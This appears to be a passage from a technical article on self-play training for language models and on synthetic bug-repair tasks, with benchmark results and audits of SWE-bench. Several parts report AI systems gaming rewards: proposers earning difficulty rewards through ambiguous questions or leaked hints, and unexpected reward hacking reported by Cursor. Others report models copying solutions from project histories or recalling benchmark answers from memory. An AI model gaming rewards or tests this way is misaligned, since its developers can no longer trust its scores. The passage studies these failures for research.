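Suppose the solver answers 12 six times, 15 three times and 8 once. The pseudo-label is 12, $\hat p$ is 0.6, and the proposer gets 0.8. If the correct answer is 15, the solver's training will still reward 12. The proposer's reward is highest when half the answers agree, but a vote that divided is a weak basis for choosing the pseudo-label.

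Despite this, R-Zero worked well at first. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%. Huang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the same model and got 46.4%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, R-Zero reached 53.7% and Absolute Zero 52.7%. Exact answers therefore don't seem to be decisive at this scale.

R-Zero's questions were also closer to the test, because its model was prompted to write competition mathematics problems. When Huang and colleagues removed the restriction to mathematics, the scores barely changed, but some of the new questions may still have been mathematical. On general reasoning benchmarks, R-Zero was ahead with the 4B model, the two methods were level with the 8B model, and Absolute Zero was ahead with a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, scoring 16.0% to R-Zero's 11.1%.

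As the questions got harder, the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, Gemini to estimate how many were correct. These are the results for the 4B model:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels according to GPT-4o | 79.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | – |
| Correct labels according to Gemini | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
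| Average mathematics score | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

The third-round score is slightly lower than the 49.9% in the paper's main comparison. The two sets of label estimates differ by as much as 14 points, and no person checked them, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but both show accuracy declining steadily. Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the labels were most accurate.

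Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the eventual fall in performance. They point out that their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving at 48.8%. But the small model improved in the round with 70.6% correct labels. Its score fell only after the next round, when 53.4% were correct, and then by 0.2 points. Wrong labels could still explain much of the decline, especially if it takes fewer of them to harm a small model. Training on the same questions with corrected answers would test this directly.

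The version that used one model for both roles did worse. By the third round, only 32.6% of its labels were correct when checked with Gemini, and its mathematics score had been falling since the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but Python computes the answers to its tasks, so overconfidence can't corrupt them.

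### Answers from documents and scores from a judge

SPICE, another self-play system from 2025, takes its answers from documents. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), it retrieves passages from a large collection to create varied problems. For instance, a proposer with a passage about a canal could ask when the canal opened and take the year from the text. This lets the proposer set questions that neither role could answer from memory.

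This allows tasks in subjects such as history and medicine, which an interpreter can't check. Unlike a majority vote, it also brings in facts the model may lack. However, the answer is correct only if the document is right and the proposer has interpreted it correctly. If the passage gives one date for the canal's opening and another for its completion, the proposer may store the wrong one.

Some tasks, such as writing a clear explanation, have no single correct answer. Language Self-Play, also from 2025, trains one model in both roles on such tasks and uses a judge model to score the responses. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, argue that a fixed judge limits how far the solver can improve, because its scores stop providing guidance once it can no longer tell good responses from better ones.

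J-Zero therefore trains the judge too, using pairs of responses ranked by how they were made. In one kind of pair, the solver's response counts as better than the proposer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. In the other, a response assembled from answers to smaller questions counts as better than one written in a single attempt.

These orderings usually hold but are not guaranteed, although Chu and colleagues describe them as known in advance. The proposer will sometimes give the better answer, and an assembled response can contradict itself. In the paper's tests, J-Zero still scored 4.2 points higher on average than competing methods on benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on those without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the others, including R-Zero, got worse after two.

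The paper's title describes self-improvement "from Zero Data", but the judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, already trained to score responses. Part of J-Zero's advantage over R-Zero, which had no such model, may therefore come from what the judge had learned before self-play began, although keeping the judge fixed gave worse results than training it.

### Why self-play levels off

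One problem is that proposers repeat themselves. R-Zero tries to prevent this by grouping questions with similar wording and deducting from the reward in proportion to the size of the group. If 32 of 128 questions fall into one group, each loses 0.25. The deduction helps, since the 4B model's mathematics score was 3.3 points lower without it. But it looks only at wording. Compare these questions:

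- One tap fills a tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 3. How long do they take together?
- Ana can paint a fence in 6 days and Ben can paint it in 3. How many days do they need if they share the work?

The two questions share few words, but the calculation is the same and both answers are 2. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies this as one of two ways a training set can look more varied than it is. The other is repetition between rounds. R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so a proposer can move from geometry to probability and later return to the same geometry problems without penalty.

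*R-Diverse* addresses both. It keeps a permanent memory of past questions and penalises the proposer for reusing them, and it measures variety by the reasoning skills required to answer the questions. Across ten benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning, it kept improving for more rounds than earlier methods and outperformed them.

Proposers can also earn the difficulty reward without creating useful problems. In R-Zero, a question with two equally plausible readings could split the solver's answers evenly and earn the maximum reward. The filter, which removes questions with very low agreement, would keep it. Filtering still removes enough bad questions to improve results. Without it, the 4B model's average fell from 49.1% to 47.4% in mathematics and from 31.2% to 26.7% on general reasoning.

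Absolute Zero's reward has a similar weakness, even though its answers are exact. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, which can be the same whether the solver is guessing or beginning to understand a problem. For example, a program might perform hundreds of multiplications and return the remainder after dividing by 4. A solver that can't follow the calculation will guess correctly about a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that earns the proposer most. The solver learns nothing useful from these lucky guesses. Zhao and colleagues don't report that this happened, and the variety of answers in their training problems increased over time.

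Even a proposer that avoids these traps may run out of things to teach. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, argue that when both roles have the same knowledge, the proposer can't set challenges beyond that knowledge, and the model's errors tend to grow. This applies most clearly to R-Zero, where everything comes from one base model. Absolute Zero gets new information from Python, because the proposer can write a program without knowing what it will return. But the interpreter can't supply facts about chemistry or introduce a kind of program that the proposer would never write.

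### SPADE: building whole environments

Liu and colleagues released SPADE in August 2026 to try to keep the supply of challenges growing. Its proposer, the Environment Designer, writes a complete interactive environment in Python instead of a single question. One function starts the task. Another takes each action, updates the situation and returns what the solver sees next, along with any reward. This allows a game or a task with software tools to continue over many turns.

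In a simple example from the paper, the solver has six guesses to find a secret word drawn from "spade", "trace", "lemon" and "graph". After each guess, the program shows which letters are right. The proposer also writes a hint, and the solver plays both with and without it. The proposer's reward is based on the difference between the two results, which Liu and colleagues call hint-based regret.

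If the hint lists the four possible words, a solver that tries them in turn will always win. If it wins 40% of games without the hint, the difference in win rate is 0.6. The difference is zero if the solver always wins without the hint, or if the game is impossible even with it. This gives SPADE some protection against problems that depend on guessing. A hint about the method wouldn't help a solver that can't carry out hundreds of multiplications, so the proposer would gain little from the remainder problem.

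A hint can also give away too much. If the task is to enter a random password and the hint contains it, the solver succeeds every time with the hint and almost never without it. The difference in success rate is close to 1, although the solver has nothing to learn. SPADE includes measures against this sort of reward exploitation, but a large difference does not by itself prove that a task is useful.

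The proposer writes both the instructions and the code that awards success, so the answers also depend on that code in a way that Absolute Zero's do not. If the instructions allow six guesses but the code stops after five, a solver that needs the sixth will fail unfairly.

Besides the model's own knowledge, SPADE's proposer draws on documents from a large collection of training text and a memory of earlier environments. Liu and colleagues found both critical to success. On eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning, SPADE with a 30-billion-parameter model scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best method using a fixed set of environments. The fixed sets included RLVE's, in which problems get harder but the kinds of problem stay the same. On benchmarks that test the use of software tools over several turns, SPADE raised one score by 5.7 points and another by 13.9.

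These results are encouraging because the model is larger than those in the earlier studies and the gains extend to tool use, which is closer to practical work. They don't show that a model can improve indefinitely by itself, since the documents supply human knowledge.

### A little human data

Human-written examples can also bring in something new. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* presents R-Few, which follows R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human-written examples each time. The solver then trains on medium-difficulty problems from both the generated and human-written sets. The examples should keep the proposer from drifting into ambiguous or repetitive questions, while the generated problems supplement a small human-written collection.

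Huang and colleagues tested the combination of the two sources differently, by training models through self-play first and then on human-labelled mathematics problems. The 4B model scored 2.35 points higher than the same model trained only on the human problems, and the 8B model scored 3.69 points higher. Mixing both kinds of problem in one training run also beat using either alone, but it didn't beat self-play followed by human data. Huang and colleagues suggest that reliable answers have more effect when the model trains on them after self-play, without pseudo-labels mixed in. The models that used both sources also received more training than those that used only human problems, which may explain some of the gain.

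## Broken repositories: software tasks whose working version is already known

The programs in Absolute Zero are a few lines long and have no use outside training. Real software projects are much larger, and many come with tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. A generator can introduce a fault into a project that passes its tests, then give it to a model to repair. The original code proves that a repair exists. Models trained on such tasks have become much better at fixing faults that people reported in real software, although audits in 2026 found many flawed tasks in the two benchmarks used to measure the improvement.

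### One small fault

Suppose a shop's software contains this function, which adds a fee to the price of each item:

```
def total(price, fee, count):
    return (price + fee) * count
```

The project has two tests, which check that `total(10, 2, 1)` gives 12 and that `total(10, 2, 3)` gives 36. The generator removes the brackets, leaving `price + fee * count`. Multiplication comes first, so the order for three items costs 16 instead of 36, while the order for one item still costs 12. The generator keeps this fault because a test that used to pass now fails. If the project had only the one-item test, nothing would fail and the generator would discard the fault.

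The solver gets the broken project, usually with a description such as "orders for several items come out too cheap". It has to find the faulty function, perhaps among hundreds of files, and fix it. The verifier then runs the tests. Restoring the brackets passes them, and so does the equally correct `price * count + fee * count`. The incorrect repair `(price + 2) * count` also passes, because both tests use a fee of 2.

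Like blanking out cells in a solved Sudoku, this needs no solver.

### SWE-smith: 50,000 faults in 128 projects

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used this method to make 50,137 tasks from 128 popular Python projects. Building earlier collections of real faults often meant reinstalling the software as it stood when each fault was reported. SWE-smith installs each project once and then breaks it hundreds of times. The whole collection cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

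| How the fault gets in | Attempts that break a test | Tasks | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model edits a function to make it faulty | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 |
| A program changes the code by a fixed rule, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 |
| The generator combines several faults | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 |
| A model rewrites a function without seeing the original code | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 |
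| A model undoes a past change to the project | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 |

In the fourth method, nobody asks the model for a fault. It tries to write the function correctly, and the generator keeps its mistakes.

The researchers had a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt 8,686 of the tasks, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,016 of its successful attempts. They tested the fine-tuned model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (reports of faults or missing features) from 12 Python projects that were not in the training data. Its score rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, the best result for an open model at the time. Claude scored 58.2%. As with the puzzle solutions from DeepSeek Reasoner, the gain came from both practising on generated tasks and learning a stronger model's working habits.

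The evidence conflicts on whether inserted faults are as useful for training as real ones. A model trained on about 500 successful attempts at SWE-smith tasks scored 28.2%, around 8 points more than an earlier model trained on SWE-Gym, a collection of real issues. However, the two models used different software for reading files and running commands, which could explain part of the difference. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) applied the same training recipe to both collections, and the model trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse, even though SWE-smith is much larger. That paper was presenting its own collection of real issues, but its comparison is better controlled.

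### Self-play SWE-RL: one model breaks and repairs

SWE-smith's faults stay the same however good the solver becomes. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single 32-billion-parameter model from Meta to insert faults as well as repair them. The model starts with an installed project and no instructions for running its tests. To insert a fault, it has to work out how the tests run and submit five files:

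1. a patch (a list of changes to the code) that introduces the fault
2. a script that runs the tests
3. a list of the test files
4. a program that converts the test output into a list of passes and failures
5. a second patch that deletes or weakens tests that catch the fault

The second patch imitates a fault that a project's existing tests miss. In the shop example, it would delete the three-item test, so the broken project would pass all the remaining tests. The solver then gets the deleted test as its only specification, with no description in words.

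Before a fault counts as valid, a program checks that the original code passes enough tests and that the fault changes enough files and makes enough tests fail. Weakening the tests must make some of those failures disappear. Finally, the program restores each changed file on its own, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass again. This stops the model from padding a small fault with irrelevant changes, but it also rejects some real faults, because if two files each break the same test, restoring either one leaves that test failing.

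The solver usually makes eight attempts at each valid fault, earning 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for inserting the fault is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the fault is invalid} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A fault that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.775, and one that it repairs in six of eight earns −0.35. The average reward for valid faults is a rescaled version of Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, so it is again highest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. But rewarding every valid fault equally worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate estimated from so few attempts is too noisy to guide the model.

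When a repair fails, the system can turn the resulting code into a new task. These tasks contain the solver's own mistakes, which should resemble the bugs that programmers introduce by accident more closely than deleted code does.

Self-play raised the model's score above the starting model's by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The researchers also trained the same starting model on the same projects using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than this comparison model on both benchmarks throughout training. But scores on Verified have a standard error of about 2 points, and repeated tests of one training run aren't independent, so the result is good evidence that self-play can match training on human-written issues and weaker evidence that it is better.

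The model's repair scores fell in a control run that trained it only to insert faults. That run used the same tools and projects, so practice with the tools can't explain the gain from self-play. Another run, which trained the model only to repair faults saved from earlier self-play, also did worse than the full system.

Developers of commercial models use similar tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a coding model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. To create some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the feature's tests. Cursor reports that creating tasks on this scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

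*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a fixed teacher model to the self-play loop. The teacher attempts each repair with the same budget as the student, and comparing the two models' results could help separate faults the student can't yet repair from faults that are impossible to repair. The fault inserter also begins by learning from developers' past repairs.

### Do inserted faults resemble real ones?

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, argue that inserted faults are unrealistic because real ones are usually accidents. They asked an agent to add a new feature to a project without disturbing anything else, and kept the result if it broke an existing test. They compared these accidental faults with SWE-smith's and with faults that the same agent introduced on purpose:

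| Average per task | Real issues (Verified) | SWE-smith | Deliberate faults | Accidents from new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the patch, in tokens | 394 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Files changed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Length of the description, in tokens | 448 | 312 | 333 | 304 |
| Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.8% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

When a language model sorted the faults by type, the accidental ones were distributed much like real faults, while SWE-smith's were mostly errors in logic and conditions. But the accidental faults are the least realistic in size, with patches 11 times as long as those for real issues.

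In both SWE-smith and *BugPilot*, a language model writes the fault descriptions from the output of the failing tests, and in SWE-smith it also sees the change that caused the fault. *SWE-Hub* (2026) points out that people reporting a fault, by contrast, usually describe symptoms because they don't know the cause. It adds that real faults often come from interactions between distant parts of a program or from unusual settings, and that small edits to one function seldom reproduce such faults.

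Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, reversed 13,407 real repairs, so that each turned working code into faulty code, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the results to produce realistic faults. Three software engineers then compared new faults from the model with real ones and chose which they would be more likely to meet in practice. For the better of two versions, they chose the model's fault 61.2% of the time. They would have chosen it about 50% of the time if they couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so they found the model's faults more realistic than the real ones. Their choices therefore measure how plausible a fault looks, which may differ from how often such faults occur.

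The faults from that version were also much harder to repair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired 33% of them, compared with 92% of the real issues in Verified. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are challenging, but unclear descriptions could have lowered the first figure, and the model's memory of published repairs could have raised the second.

### Which faults are useful for training

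Three studies compared types of fault by training on them, and in each one the least useful came from asking a model directly for a fault:

- Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful repairs of each type. It scored 5.7% on Verified after training on deliberate edits, 8.6% with rule-based changes, 8.8% with rewritten functions and 9.2% with undone changes. Each score has a margin of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the last three are indistinguishable.
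- Sonwane and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 49.9% and trained it on about 1,200 more successful repairs. Deliberate faults added nothing, SWE-smith's added 0.7 points, and accidental faults added 2.1. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the same training on accidental faults lowered the score by 0.7 points.
- When Wei and colleagues simply asked for a fault, the model tended to make trivial changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing removals with undone changes from the project's history worked best.

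Most of these differences are small, but three separate studies agree, which makes the pattern more convincing. Realism doesn't fully explain it, since a rule that deletes a loop doesn't produce the kind of mistake programmers usually make. A model asked to introduce a fault may keep producing the same few familiar kinds, which gives the solver less variety.

Yang and colleagues also got steadily better results when they kept the number of training examples at 700 but drew the tasks from more projects, going from 4 to 25, 50 and 100. Choosing harder tasks made no consistent difference.

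They also varied the descriptions while keeping the faults the same. Training with descriptions written by a language model gave a score of 7.7%, compared with 7.8% for the original human descriptions and 7.3% when the failing test replaced the description. On Verified, the model trained with tests tried to reproduce the fault for only 127 of the 500 issues, compared with 379 for the model trained on written descriptions. The self-play solver always gets tests, so it may also lose the habit of reproducing faults.

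### What faulty benchmarks can still show

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole set, had serious flaws. Some tests require details that the issue doesn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three faults.

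The audit also found that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some published repairs or issue descriptions from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a review by engineers judged 34.1% broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Wei and colleagues delete that history from their training tasks to prevent such copying.

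Tests that reject correct repairs lower the scores of both trained and untrained models, so they tend to make gains from training look smaller. If 30% of Pro's tasks were impossible for every model, a gain of 7.8 points overall would be about 11 points on the rest. Tests that accept incomplete repairs can inflate gains, because a model trained to satisfy tests may get better at writing repairs that do only what the tests check. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of Pro's tasks.

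Memorised answers are a problem mainly when comparing models with different starting points. Two models built from the same starting model were trained on the same published repairs, although later training could make one better at recalling them. The most reliable results are therefore comparisons that keep the starting model and the projects the same, such as training by self-play versus training on human-written issues. An absolute score such as 40.2% is much weaker evidence of how many real faults a model could repair.

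### From repair to other software work

Both systems reach level 4 and come closer to level 5, practical work, than the earlier cases do. The models trained only on artificial faults but were evaluated on issues that somebody once needed resolved. The self-play model also had to work from written descriptions after practising on tests. But developers had already resolved the benchmark issues, and tests determine whether a new solution counts.

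The training tasks and most of the benchmark tasks also involve changing an existing program to meet a fixed standard, so the results don't show whether a model has become better at designing a new system, choosing between workable designs, or writing code that other people can maintain. Tests rarely measure these skills, and breaking a working repository can't easily produce tasks that require them, because such tasks have no working version to start from.

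Unclear requirements are a particular difficulty. A working programmer who gets a vague request can ask what the person wants. The audits had to count vague requests as defects because the tests accept only one reading and the model can't ask. Wei and colleagues doubt that self-play alone would help, arguing that a model can't learn to communicate well with people by practising only with itself and needs continued contact with human language.
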